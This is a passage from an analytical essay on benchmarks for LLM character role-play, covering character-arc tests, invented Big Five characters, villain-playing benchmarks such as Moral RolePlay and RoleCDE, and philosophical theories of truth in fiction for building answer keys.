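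- **Reasoning.** Does the character react to the same thing, interpret it in the same way, and have the same goal and plan?
- **Fit between the two.** Could the thought in the reference answer have led to the action in the reply? This catches a reply that is coherent in itself but belongs to a different state of mind.
- **Trajectory.** Across all phases of the arc, do the replies change in the right direction, at the right points and by the right amount? A model that gives nearly the same reply in every phase scores low here, even if each reply looks reasonable alone.

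The overall score is the average of these four measures over the three kinds of scene.

Song and colleagues tested six models with six kinds of context. The simplest gives only the character's name and the current chapter. The others add summaries of the previous five chapters, six retrieved passages, a combination of both modelled on LifeChoice, TimeChara's hints about time and presence, or the character's arc. The prompt includes the arc only up to the current chapter and leaves out anything that would show where the character is heading.

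The table compares the arc with the best of the other five contexts. The last three columns, calculated from the published scores, show how the gain varies by kind of scene.

| Model | Best other context | Arc | Gain | Gain, book scenes | Gain, new scenes in same world | Gain, outside that world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.1 | 59.7 | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.5 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 62.4 | +4.7 | +0.5 | +5.2 | +7.7 |
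| Qwen3 8B | 40.9 | 43.1 | +2.2 | −3.0 | +4.5 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.4 | 50.1 | +2.7 | −1.2 | +2.7 | +5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on arcs | 48.5 | 56.9 | +8.4 | −1.1 | +12.2 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on arcs | 52.0 | 60.4 | +8.4 | −5.6 | +12.0 | +13.1 |

All six models get their best overall score with the arc, by 2.2 to 8.4 points. The two models that Song and colleagues trained using arcs from the other twelve works gain the most, and the other four gain 2.2 to 4.7 points. None of the six is a leading commercial model.

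On scenes from the book, retrieved passages worked better than the arc for four of the six models. This is unsurprising, since the search can find the passage the question came from, including what the character does next. Invented scenes have no such passage, and Song and colleagues attribute the larger gains on those scenes to this difference.

The way the questions are written may also be part of why the arc helps most outside the story's world. Song and colleagues had a model check whether the reference answers for neighbouring phases differed. It flagged at least one doubtful pair in 69% of the questions about book scenes, 35% of those about new scenes in the same world, and 23% of those about scenes outside it. A model inventing a scene can design it to bring out the arc. The novelist wrote the book's scenes for other reasons, and they often leave the character only one sensible thing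 to do.

The arc is the only one of the six contexts that describes the character's psychology, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from knowing how the character changes and how much from having any psychological description. LifeChoice originally used experts' descriptions of the characters, which helped GPT-4 a great deal, but here chapter summaries replace them. A comparison with an ordinary personality profile, without phases, would help separate the two effects.

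Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to help narrow this down, with about 120 questions for each of three models. In one, they gave the model the arc of a different character from the same novel, labelled with the right character's name. Qwen3 32B did no better with this arc than with no context, and its trained version did clearly worse. The content of the arc therefore matters, and its format alone doesn't help.

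In the other experiment, they cut the arc down to the name of each dimension and the number and label of the current phase, about a fortieth of the original length. The two untrained models did almost as well with this hint as with the full arc, within 2.6 points on every measure. The trained model kept only about half its gain.

Song and colleagues conclude that faithful role-play requires tracking a character's trajectory. But the experiment with the short hint suggests that the untrained models needed little more than a few words about the character's present state, since the hint contains almost nothing about earlier phases.

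A check on the trajectory measure supports the same conclusion. Song and colleagues put each model's replies in reverse order, so that the reply for the last phase stood in for the first, and scored them again. The trained 32B model lost 23.0 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the best overall score, lost only 6.3. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's characters had changed much from phase to phase, reversing the replies should have lowered its score far more.

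To test whether the models had just remembered these famous books, Song and colleagues used two less popular Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*, with 253 questions about seven characters. The arc again gave all six models their best score, by 3.8 to 12.5 points. They report that the gains again grew with distance from the source, but both DeepSeek models gained more on new scenes in the same world than on scenes outside it.

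The scores without any context are better evidence about memory. Given only the name and chapter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 on the five main works and 49.6 on the two lesser-known ones, and the other models' scores dropped by one to four points between the two groups. The books differ in other ways, but fame doesn't seem to help much, as one would hope with invented situations. However, the two lesser-known novels have been freely available online for years, so they were probably in the models' training data.

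### Whose account of Harry?

In *ARCANE*, the model that writes the reference answers works from the phase descriptions, and the model under test receives the same descriptions in its prompt. A high score may therefore mean that the tested model understands the character, or only that its answers match those of the pipeline that also wrote the descriptions.

This could go wrong with Harry, because "empathic forgiveness" is a debatable description of him in Book 5. He is shaken to learn that his father bullied Snape at school, but at the end of the book he tries to torture the witch who killed his godfather Sirius, and he blames Snape for the death. Suppose one model receives passages from those chapters and has Harry refuse to help the bully, while another receives "empathic forgiveness" in its prompt and has him agree. The second model would score higher, although a reader of the novel could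 defend either answer.

The quality checks don't remove this problem. To check that each reference answer fits its phase, another model guesses the phase from the answer, using the same phase descriptions. If the guess is more than one phase off, the pipeline rewrites or drops the answer. The remaining answers express the arc more clearly, even if the arc is wrong.

Human readers are the main safeguard. For the five works in the main test, three people who said they had read the book rated each proposed arc. They accepted 205 of 223, 147 of them unanimously. One of the 18 they rejected was for Fernand Mondego in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Its description included the false claim that he and Edmond Dantès never meet directly.

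Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement between raters for chance, just as the chance-corrected score corrects accuracy. The observed agreement was 0.770 and chance alone would give 0.761, so kappa is (0.770 − 0.761) / (1 − 0.761), or about 0.04. Song and colleagues object that kappa is misleading when nearly all ratings are positive, as 86% of these were, and they are right that the low value doesn't show the readers were careless. But because the readers accepted almost everything, their ratings are also little evidence that they can tell a good arc from a mediocre one. They also saw the proposed phases and the model critics' opinions before rating, which may have made the arcs seem more convincing.

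Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same pipeline produces the arcs and the answers, and that only readers can check one against the other. In a first check, three people who knew the novels saw 15 scenes for Ron Weasley with their reference answers, but not his arc, and judged whether each answer was defensible for Ron at that point in the story. A majority found all 15 defensible, including the 12 that a model had invented.

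This is encouraging, but a result of 15 out of 15 could still occur if almost one answer in five were indefensible. A more basic problem is that "defensible" is a low standard for a test meant to tell phases apart. Readers might have found an answer meant for Ron in a later book just as defensible. A stronger check would be to show readers the answers for two phases side by side and ask which belongs to the earlier Ron.

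The same readers also compared Qwen3 32B's replies with and without the arc, not knowing which was which. They reached a majority on 11 of 15 pairs and preferred the reply with the arc in 7 of those. They preferred it in all five of the decided pairs about situations outside the world of the book, but in only two of the other six. There are too few pairs to show a preference either way.

Training makes the problem more serious because a model can learn the pipeline's patterns from other novels. With the arc in its prompt, Qwen3 32B scored 50.1 before training and 60.4 after. The trained model writes in the first person, while the original usually writes in the third person, so Song and colleagues checked whether this style alone had raised the score. They told the untrained model to write in the first person, and its score on a sample of 150 questions fell from 53.8 to 50.0. Style is therefore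 unlikely to explain the gain, but the trained model may have become better at predicting what the pipeline would write.

### Characters with no book behind them

An account of a published character can be wrong. *HEART-Bench* avoids this problem by inventing its characters, so its accounts of them are true by definition.

The eleven characters are based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, one character scores 0.95 out of 1 and another 0.10. The eleventh character scores 0.50 on all five. A model turned each set of scores into a profile with an occupation, a way of thinking and eight habits. Four experts, most of them psychologists or neuroscientists, reviewed the profiles. A model then wrote 1,000 first-person memories for each character, from ages 6 to 50.

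All 11 characters face the same 64 situations, eight for each of eight stages of life. In one, a schoolchild has done nearly all the work for a group presentation. Just before the group goes on stage, a teammate admits leaving their model of the solar system on the bus and begs the child to blame the cleaners. Then the teacher walks in and asks where the model is.

To establish the answers, language models from three companies each proposed a response for every pairing of character and situation. Three experts compared the proposals without knowing which model had written them, and the fourth settled disagreements and rewrote responses where necessary. The experts dropped 31 of the 704 pairings, which left 673 four-option questions. The three wrong options in each question are the approved responses of other characters in the same situation, so each is a sensible thing for somebody to do,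 unlike the exaggerated wrong options in the *Persuasion* question.

In one question, a very introverted game developer files a complaint about an injustice in the community. The developer files the same complaint in all four options. In the right one, the developer prepares carefully, acts without allies and uses few words. In the others, the developer gathers supporters, moralises or assigns blame.

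The model under test doesn't see the profile. It gets the character's occupation, the situation, the options and, in most runs, memories retrieved for that situation. Without memories, the 16 models scored between 24.5% and 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the options alone don't give away the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 16, got these results on the full set:

| What Gemini 3.8 Flash received | Accuracy (%) | Chance-corrected |
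|---|---|---|
| No memories or profile | 25.9 | 0.01 |
| 30 memories | 64.9 | 0.53 |
| Profile | 73.0 | 0.64 |
| Profile and 30 memories | 77.7 | 0.70 |

The profile helps more than the memories, as expected, because the experts chose the answers to fit it. The 13-point gain from adding the profile to the memories suggests that the model often fails to infer what someone is like from their experiences.

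Four psychology students answered 150 of the questions using the memories but no profile, and got 80.8% right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 64.0% on the same questions with the same information. The students may have had a small advantage because they answered the questions in sequence and could compare options across them, which the models could not do.

Experts also largely agreed with the answer key. A separate team of three answered 176 of the questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed option on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. This is much stronger evidence than a judgment that an answer is defensible, because the experts had to choose it over three plausible alternatives.

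Another experiment tested whether the memories help because they reveal the character or merely because they relate to the situation. Randomly chosen memories of the right character were far more useful than another character's memories for the same situation. Averaged over all 16 models, accuracy was 42.6% with the right character's memories for the situation, 36.7% with random memories of that character, and 23.5% with another character's memories for the situation.

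Gemini models did best, leading by 18 points even on questions whose correct answers other companies' models had drafted. A Gemini model had drafted 497 of the 673 correct answers, which could have helped Gemini models, but their lead was only 3.7 points larger on those questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

The invented characters are easier to test partly because they are simpler than characters in good novels. Ten of the 11 have one extreme trait, and the model that wrote their memories had instructions to express their habits. A novelist rarely provides a thousand pieces of evidence for the same personality. The profiles stay fixed for life, so *HEART-Bench* can test whether a model tells characters apart, but not whether it detects that a character has changed.

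Some characters were much harder to predict than others. With memories, the 16 models averaged 57.9% for the highly conscientious project manager but only 28.1% for the careless freelance programmer, barely better than guessing. One possible reason is that models tend to pick the orderly, responsible option whoever they are playing.

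## Does the model choose as the character or by its own values?

A model that picks the responsible option whoever it is playing will score well whenever the character is responsible. That score can be mistaken for good role-play, even though the model would have given the same answers with no character at all. The risk is greatest in tests where every character is decent, such as *Beyond One World*, which leaves out villains.

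A model's own values can be almost identical to a good character's. In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0. On conscientiousness and integrity, GPT-4 averaged 4.92 out of 5 with no role and 4.95 when playing a character high in that trait. ERNIE averaged 5.00 and 4.99. These scores are too close to show whether either model was playing a character.

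### Two controls

Researchers can use two controls to check whether the model chooses as the character or by its own values. In the no-character control, they give the model the same dilemma without a character to see what it chooses by default. In the opposite-character control, they give it the dilemma while it plays a character with opposite values, who should choose differently.

Here is a made-up example. A test has 100 dilemmas, each with a generous option and a selfish one. The reformed Scrooge should always take the generous option, and the miser he used to be should always take the selfish one. Two models make these choices:

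| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generous choices with no character | 85 | 85 |
| Generous choices as the reformed Scrooge | 88 | 88 |
| Generous choices as the miser | 70 | 20 |

Both models would score 88% on a test that used only the reformed Scrooge. That score is weak evidence that they choose as the character, because the no-character control shows that both make almost as many generous choices by default. Only the opposite-character control distinguishes the models, since Model A gets 30% right as the miser and Model B gets 80%.

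If *g* is the share of generous choices a model makes when playing the reformed Scrooge and *h* is the share when playing the miser, its average accuracy across the two roles is (*g* + 1 − *h*) / 2. With two options, the chance-corrected score is *g* − *h*, which is 0.18 for Model A and 0.68 for Model B. A model that ignores the character has *g* = *h* and scores 0, however often it chooses generously.

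A model could still get a perfect score here by making every bad character as bad as possible. Adding questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the character's values helps. In an example from *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a model plays someone who likes or avoids risk, and chooses both a sales region and the colour of a phone case. The character's attitude to risk should affect the choice of region but not the colour. A stable choice of colour isn't enough by itself, because a model that ignored the character description would be just as stable.

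### What the character changes

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had a model play all the main characters from there. For the no-character control, they reran the model at each of 3,846 decisions with the character's personality and goals removed, keeping only the name, location and factual memories. Twenty of the stories appeared in magazines in 2026, so their characters' names should tell the model very little.

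A judge model labelled each action by how hard the character pushed: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line, for example by force or deception. Without seeing the action, it also judged which labels suited the character's description. Adherence is the share of actions that suit the character, which is what fidelity scores normally measure. Efficacy is the share that suit the character and also differ from what the role-playing model did without the description.

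The model's default choice already suited the character in about three out of four decisions. The character description changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. The model by default held back where the character would have pressed on in one in six.

The labels are coarse, so efficacy may understate the description's effect. Stealing a letter and threatening its owner are very different acts, but both count as crossing a line. With five of the six models, characters crossed a line about four times in five when the description called for it, so those models weren't simply avoiding such choices.

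Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters during the story about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, but a character's interview score didn't predict how much its description changed its choices.

ERNIE shows the same gap between description and choice in a more extreme form. It answered questions about cruelty as a cruel character would, but playing evil characters hardly changed its moral choices. On the questionnaire, it scored 4.94 for cruelty when playing a cruel character, up from 1.86 with no role. Jiao and colleagues also had both of their models answer moral dilemmas as characters with various levels of good or evil traits, and estimated how closely the choices followed moral norms. GPT-4's estimate fell from 0.39 for the set of good traits to −0.21 for the set of evil ones, while ERNIE's fell only from 0.36 to 0.35.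 Each set mixed high and low levels of its traits, which should shrink the difference. But even within the evil set, the level of each trait had almost no relation to how closely ERNIE followed norms, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.07.

### From paragons to villains

*Too Good to be Bad* introduced the Moral RolePlay benchmark in November 2025. The benchmark compares good characters with bad ones, but it has no control in which the model answers without playing a character. The researchers started from a large collection of scenes from novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character a moral level and several traits from a list of 77. Villains made up 2.6% of the collection, so the researchers built a balanced test set of 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 characters at each moral level.

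The model under test gets a profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform the character as an expert actor, and continues the story. An LLM judge then lists everything that doesn't fit the character's traits and gives each fault 1 to 5 points. The score is

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of these points, *M* is the largest single deduction, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A villain who speaks ten times and has faults of 3 and 2 points scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7. The averages for 18 models were:

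| Level | Characters | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon from *A Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Most of the drop is between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, so making a character selfish seems to give models more trouble than then adding malice. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed the prompt from "You are playing the role of" to "You are the character of", and when they let seven of the models reason first.

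The bonus for speaking may be a flaw. The researchers added it because a longer reply has more chances to go wrong, but the bonus for about four turns of dialogue equals the whole 0.59 gap between paragons and villains. If models wrote shorter scenes for villains, part of that gap would come from length. The paper doesn't report the number of turns at each level.

Among villains' traits, "hypocritical", "deceitful" and "selfish" had the highest average penalties, at 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. The researchers conclude that models struggle with whatever contradicts their training to be honest and helpful, but other results in the study make this less clear. Of the ten most common traits, "loyal" had the highest penalty at every moral level, from 3.43 for paragons to 3.74 for villains, and it is hard to see why safety training would discourage loyalty. Penalties for "resilient" also rose steadily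 as the characters got worse. The penalties may therefore depend more on the kind of character who has a trait than on the trait itself.

Among the 18 models, skill at playing villains was almost unrelated to general popularity, as measured by the Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.02. GLM-4.6, from Zhipu, was best at villains and tenth in the Arena, while a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that shared first place in the Arena came fourteenth at villains. All the models had fairly similar Arena scores, though, and a wider range of models might show some relation.

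The published version of *Too Good to be Bad* acknowledges that the results may not carry over to games, mythology or languages other than English.

### When the role's values are unethical

Moral RolePlay scores a whole performance, while *RoleCDE*, from June 2026, looks only at the choice. It always sets the role's values against ethical norms. Its roles are invented people described mainly by their jobs or hobbies, such as a trade compliance officer, rather than characters from fiction. GPT-4o expanded about 8,000 one-sentence descriptions into profiles. For each profile, it wrote a scenario, three ethical values, a conflicting value for the role, and three dilemmas (easy, medium and hard). After human checks, 23,871 dilemmas remained.

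The prompt lists the ethical values and then states the role's own value, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the profile. The model chooses one of two options and gives a reason. An LLM judge sorts the response into one of four types:

- **Role-following:** it takes the role's option without weighing the other side.
- **Role-compromise:** it weighs both sides and takes the role's option.
- **Alignment-compromise:** it weighs both sides and takes the ethical option.
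- **Alignment-following:** it takes the ethical option without weighing the other side.

The first two types count as role-consistent. Here are the results for seven of the 17 models, in percent:

| Model | Role-following | Role-compromise | Alignment-compromise | Alignment-following | Role-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 26.8 | 14.7 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 37.2 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 19.8 | 56.5 |
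| DeepSeek V3 | 42.8 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 37.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 3.5 | 28.6 | 48.4 | 23.0 |
| Grok 3 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 58.9 | 18.8 | 22.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 68.6 | 18.7 | 12.6 |

Of the 17 models, GPT-4.1 has the highest role-consistent share, 59%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest, 13%. GPT-5.1's four shares add up to only about 85%. The rest may have been refusals or replies that the judge couldn't classify, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. The paper's formula divides by the total of the four types, so GPT-5.1's role-consistent share should be 29%.

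Random choice would give 50%, so GPT-4.1's chance-corrected score is 0.17 and Claude Haiku 4.5's is −0.75. A score that far below zero can't come from guessing. Either the model systematically prefers the ethical option, or it picks that option for another reason, possibly its position, since the ethical option is always A. Swapping the options in half of the dilemmas would have shown whether position explains the score.

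The answer key is also questionable, because a role's assigned value sometimes contradicts the rest of its profile. One profile describes a community leader who connects her neighbours and reports local problems, but her assigned value is to "champion individual autonomy and personal gain over communal considerations". In the dilemma, an influential resident threatens to withdraw support unless she puts his demands first. A model gets no credit for having her stand up for the community, though the rest of her profile suggests she would. Reviewers had to confirm that the values conflicted with each other, but not that they suited the person.

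### Why do models hold back?

Both *Too Good to be Bad* and *RoleCDE* blame safety training, in which developers teach a model to be honest and avoid harm. *RoleCDE* has the better evidence. Its prompt states the role's value, and one of the two options plainly matches it, so a model that chooses the other option probably understood the task. Newer models from the same company also chose the role's option less often. The share fell from 59% for GPT-4.1 to 25% for GPT-5.1, and from 51% for DeepSeek V3 to 23% for V3.2. But those models differ in many ways besides safety training, and neither paper compares the same model before and after that training.

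*Too Good to be Bad* claims that playing villains lowers scores most for models known for strong safety training, such as Claude. The four Claude models scored between 0.64 and 0.81 points lower as villains than as paragons, compared with an average drop of 0.59. But Grok 4 Fast, which the paper doesn't single out as strongly aligned, dropped 0.72 without reasoning and 0.75 with it.

Models often write villains who aren't mild, which we wouldn't expect if safety training simply made models too nice. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of the king Erawan. Both are schemers, but Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve shout insults and Erawan fly into a rage and start shoving. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages deceit more than open aggression. The model may also have just written a stock villain. That would fit the scores for Francis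 Begbie, the violent and impulsive brawler of *Trainspotting*, who had an average penalty of 1.29, while Kate, the cold manipulator of *East of Eden*, had 3.70.

Questionnaires show that models can express bad values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 played eight toxic characters, including a fanatical preacher obsessed with purity, and scored low on care and fairness.

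Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues found that models exaggerated dark personalities in moral dilemmas, according to *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a Beautiful Minds newsletter article by a co-creator of one of the scales they used. They compared 404 people with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. People with darker personalities were somewhat less sensitive to moral norms, but the models' dark characters had almost no sensitivity to them. The models also played narcissists, psychopaths, sadists and Machiavellians in basically the same way. A test that gave credit for any wicked choice would have scored the models well despite these differences from people.

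The prompt's wording may also explain some of the ethical choices. *RoleCDE* tells the model to give "a clear reason why the persona should make that choice". "Should" can refer to what the persona would do or to what would be right, and a model that reads it the second way will recommend the ethical option. Moral RolePlay avoids this ambiguity by telling the model that it is an actor, but models still scored lower there when playing villains, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

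Moral RolePlay is more exposed to another problem, because its judge may be biased against villainous answers. The paper doesn't name the judge or compare its scores with human ones. If the judge took points off for cruelty even when it suited the character, villains would score lower however well the models played them.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry that LLM judges mark villains down. It had 21 LLM judges compare pairs of answers and found that they often agree about the qualities of each answer but disagree about how much those qualities matter. When 19 of the judges compared two answers about home workouts, all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 whose verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places found the first more insightful. But the 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which answer was better overall. Similarly, two judges might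 agree that a villain's reply is menacing but disagree about whether to count that against it, though the workout example doesn't show that judges actually mark villains down.

A judge's taste matters less in *RoleCDE*, because each response includes an explicit choice between A and B. Four judges classified the same responses, and the share they labeled role-consistent ranged from 9% to 13%. They should have agreed exactly on explicit choices, but errors of this size can't explain the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1.

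Safety training is therefore the most likely main cause of the ethical choices in *RoleCDE*. The lower villain scores in Moral RolePlay are harder to explain, because stereotyped acting, a biased judge and the bonus for length could each account for part of the gap of 0.59.

### Is holding back a mistake?

Both benchmarks treat reluctance as a failure of fidelity, which is usually right for fiction. If Joffrey responds to a hungry, angry crowd with sympathy, the model has got him wrong, and a novelist or game designer would have to rewrite the scene. No real person is worse off when one invented character deceives another. A model that can't write a convincing liar is also less useful for stories that help readers recognise liars.

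Outside fiction, the same reluctance can be what the developer intended. In one *RoleCDE* scenario, the trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor violation when doing so could delay an urgent shipment. A company might use a model for work like this, and it would presumably want the violation reported even if the prompt described the officer as caring most about profit. A low role-consistent score would then be desirable. Because the roles are mostly ordinary people in realistic situations, the benchmark can't easily separate poor acting from sound judgment.

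The two views conflict most in long conversations with a companion chatbot, where a user may ask for a cruel character and later be in real distress. It would then be better for the model to stop, even though staying in character would be more faithful. A fidelity score that counts every break in character as an error would penalise the model for stopping, so a benchmark should report explicit refusals and breaks in character separately from inaccurate portrayals.

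Researchers could also test whether a model plays a villain unfaithfully because it predicts his behavior wrongly or because its own preferences override the role. They would give the model each dilemma twice, once in character and once as a question about the character, such as "What would Joffrey do here?" If the model predicts cruelty but chooses kindness when playing him, its own preferences are overriding the role. If it also predicts kindness, its prediction about him is wrong. Neither Moral RolePlay nor *RoleCDE* includes this comparison, so their scores combine the two kinds of error.

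## What should a test do when canon is contradictory, silent or open to interpretation?

Joffrey is clearly cruel, so it is fair to mark a model down for making him kind. It is harder to grade answers about Nora Helmer, who leaves her husband and three young children at the end of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879) to find out who she is and what she believes. A test might ask what she would do if one of the children fell dangerously ill a month later, but no scene in the play settles this. She once forged a signature to pay for a journey that saved her sick husband's life, which suggests that she would go home. But she also thinks she is unfit to bring up her children and refuses to see them before she leaves, so she might stay away.

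### Why a question may have no single answer

Continuities can contradict each other. In the original comics, Peter Parker builds the devices that shoot Spider-Man's webs, while in the 2002 film the webs come out of his wrists. "How do you shoot your webs?" has two correct answers unless the test specifies a version. The philosopher Paolini Paoletti (2026) distinguishes a character's original author from later authors who write about the same character. A test could always follow the original author's version, but it would then ignore most of what people know about Spider-Man. That rule also wouldn't settle cases where the original author wrote conflicting versions. Ibsen, for example, wrote a second ending to *A Doll's House* for German theatres, in which Nora can't bring herself to leave.

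Authors also revise facts after publication. In the first edition of *The Hobbit* (1937), Gollum offers his magic ring as the prize in a riddle contest. When he can't find it, he apologises and shows Bilbo the way out. Tolkien rewrote the chapter for the 1951 edition, where Gollum never offers the ring and sets out to kill Bilbo. The correct answer to a question about whether Gollum honoured the bet therefore depends on the edition. Tolkien later explained the old version as Bilbo's lie about how he got the ring.

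A narrator or witness may also be wrong. In Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, Charles Kinbote edits the last poem of John Shade, whom a gunman has shot dead. Kinbote believes that he himself is the exiled king of Zembla and that the gunman was an assassin who had come to kill him. Other details suggest that the man was an escaped patient who mistook Shade for the judge who had locked him up. Although it is hard to establish from the plot whom the gunman wanted to kill, a model playing Kinbote should say that he was the target. An answer key that recorded only what really happened would mark that faithful reply wrong.

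Finally, canon leaves some questions open, such as whether Sherlock Holmes is right-handed or what Nora does after she leaves her husband at the end of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*.

### What is true in a story beyond what the author wrote?

Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, yet Holmes surely has one. So we shouldn't throw out a question just because the text doesn't state the answer. We need a way to tell what a story implies from what it leaves open.

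In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed a rule that compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. For the Holmes stories, the rule compares worlds in which somebody tells the stories as known fact. A claim is true in the stories if some such world where it holds is more like ours, on balance, than any such world where it doesn't. People in our world have livers, so Holmes has one too. But a world where his liver is large can be as much like ours as one where it is small, so its size remains open.

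Lewis's second version of the rule replaces our world with the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed a woman after climbing down a bell rope. Some readers have argued that the snake must be a Russell's viper, and that a Russell's viper can't climb ropes. If so, Holmes got the case wrong under the first version but right under the second, since Doyle's public believed nothing about snakes that ruled out his solution.

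The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that both versions count too much as true. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, the first version makes this true in the Holmes stories too. The second makes it true in a typical Victorian novel that God exists, even if the novelist takes no position, and true in many works that women are inferior to men.

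The last example matters for Nora because much of Ibsen's first audience assumed that a woman's first duty was to her husband and children. If we treat that belief as a fact about Nora's world, she probably goes home, but the play attacks that belief. If we use modern psychology instead, we may give her motives that Ibsen never imagined. Both the model answering the question and the person writing the answer key have to choose which background assumptions to use.

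Genre causes another difficulty. In a traditional zombie story, zombies stumble instead of running even if the author never mentions how they walk, and neither facts about our world nor common beliefs about it explain why. The philosopher Kendall Walton concludes that principles for filling such gaps are only rules of thumb and that no single rule covers every story. If he is right, no formula can produce a complete answer key from a plot and some background facts.

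Unreliable narrators require a further adjustment. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who makes ever wilder boasts. Lewis says we should imagine a world in which a man really is telling these lies, not one in which the boasts are true. The philosopher Gregory Currie doesn't use possible worlds. In his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the story's imagined teller believes it. When the narrator is unreliable, this teller is a separate, hidden figure who knows the truth.

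Alex Byrne objects that some stories contain no intelligent life, so nobody in them could tell the story. Others find the hidden teller contrived. Currie's theory is still more practical for testing, because researchers can ask informed readers what they infer but can't inspect a possible world.

### Scoring a contradiction

Doyle sometimes puts Dr. Watson's war wound in his shoulder and sometimes in his leg. Lewis suggests splitting an inconsistent story into consistent parts, working out what is true in each, and combining the results in one of two ways. The method of intersection accepts only what is true in every part, so Watson has a wound but its location is left open. The method of union accepts whatever is true in at least one part, so it is true that he has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both, because no part contains two wounds.

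Lewis first favoured intersection but later preferred union, because intersection discards things that the author explicitly wrote. Either method could serve as a scoring rule. A test based on intersection would leave out "Where were you wounded?" and include only the question of whether Watson was wounded. With union, either "in the shoulder" or "in the leg" would count as correct, but a reply that claims two wounds would not. Union seems better for role-play, since a model playing Watson has to give some answer, and a user will notice if the location of the wound changes during the conversation.

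The method doesn't suit stories that depend on a contradiction, such as one about a box that is both empty and not empty, because splitting them up removes the contradiction. Few questions about popular characters involve this problem.

### Does "What would she do?" always have an answer?

Many philosophers think that fictional characters are incomplete. Ronen (2009), in *Fictional entities, incomplete beings*, quotes the philosopher Roman Ingarden, who held that a literary work always needs supplementing and that readers can never complete it.

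The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018) sets out two main ways to understand the details that canon leaves out. On one view, many possible men fit everything Doyle wrote about Holmes. Each is a complete person, but they had different parents and childhoods, and we can't tell which of them is Holmes. On the other view, which goes back to Alexius Meinong, there is one Holmes, and he lacks some properties that any real person would have. He isn't right-handed, left-handed or ambidextrous, although it is true of him that he is one of the three.

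Whether Nora would go home may be unsettled in the same way as Holmes's handedness. Perhaps many possible Noras fit the play, and some go home while others don't. Or perhaps there is one Nora, and neither "she would go home" nor "she would stay away" is true of her. On both views, a tester should not mark either answer as the only correct one.

Some invented dilemmas still have a clear answer. If somebody offered Nora a small sum to abandon a sick child in the snow, she would refuse on any sensible reading of the play. But Lewis's rule is all or nothing. If Nora stays away in even one of the closest worlds, then "she would go home" isn't true in the play, even if she goes home in all the others. Most interesting dilemmas would count as open by this standard, including those on which nearly all readers agree, so a test needs one that allows for degrees.

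Readers' answers can help show whether a text settles a question, but they are imperfect evidence. Two readers of *A Doll's House* may disagree because Ibsen left the matter open, or because one of them has forgotten that Nora forged a signature. Readers may also all agree because they share an assumption that isn't in the play, as a Victorian audience might have done.

### Naming the version and the moment

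The simplest remedy is to state which version of the character the question is about. Ngokpol and colleagues name the source work, and Ahn and colleagues name the book and a moment in the story. This limits the question to a consistent part of the canon, and it works well for Spider-Man's webs, which differ between versions.

Naming a universe in the question works less well when the name covers several continuities. Ngokpol and colleagues list the Marvel Database as one of their universes, but it is a fan encyclopedia of Marvel's comics, which have many continuities. Specifying a moment in the story may not be precise enough either. An hour after leaving Gollum's cave, Bilbo remembers different events in the 1937 and 1951 editions of *The Hobbit*, so the question has to name the edition as well.

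Always naming the version of a character also makes a test less like ordinary use. A person who wants to talk to Spider-Man may not specify a continuity, and a good model should then pick one and stay with it. Such a test can't measure whether the model does this.

### Leaving out the difficult cases

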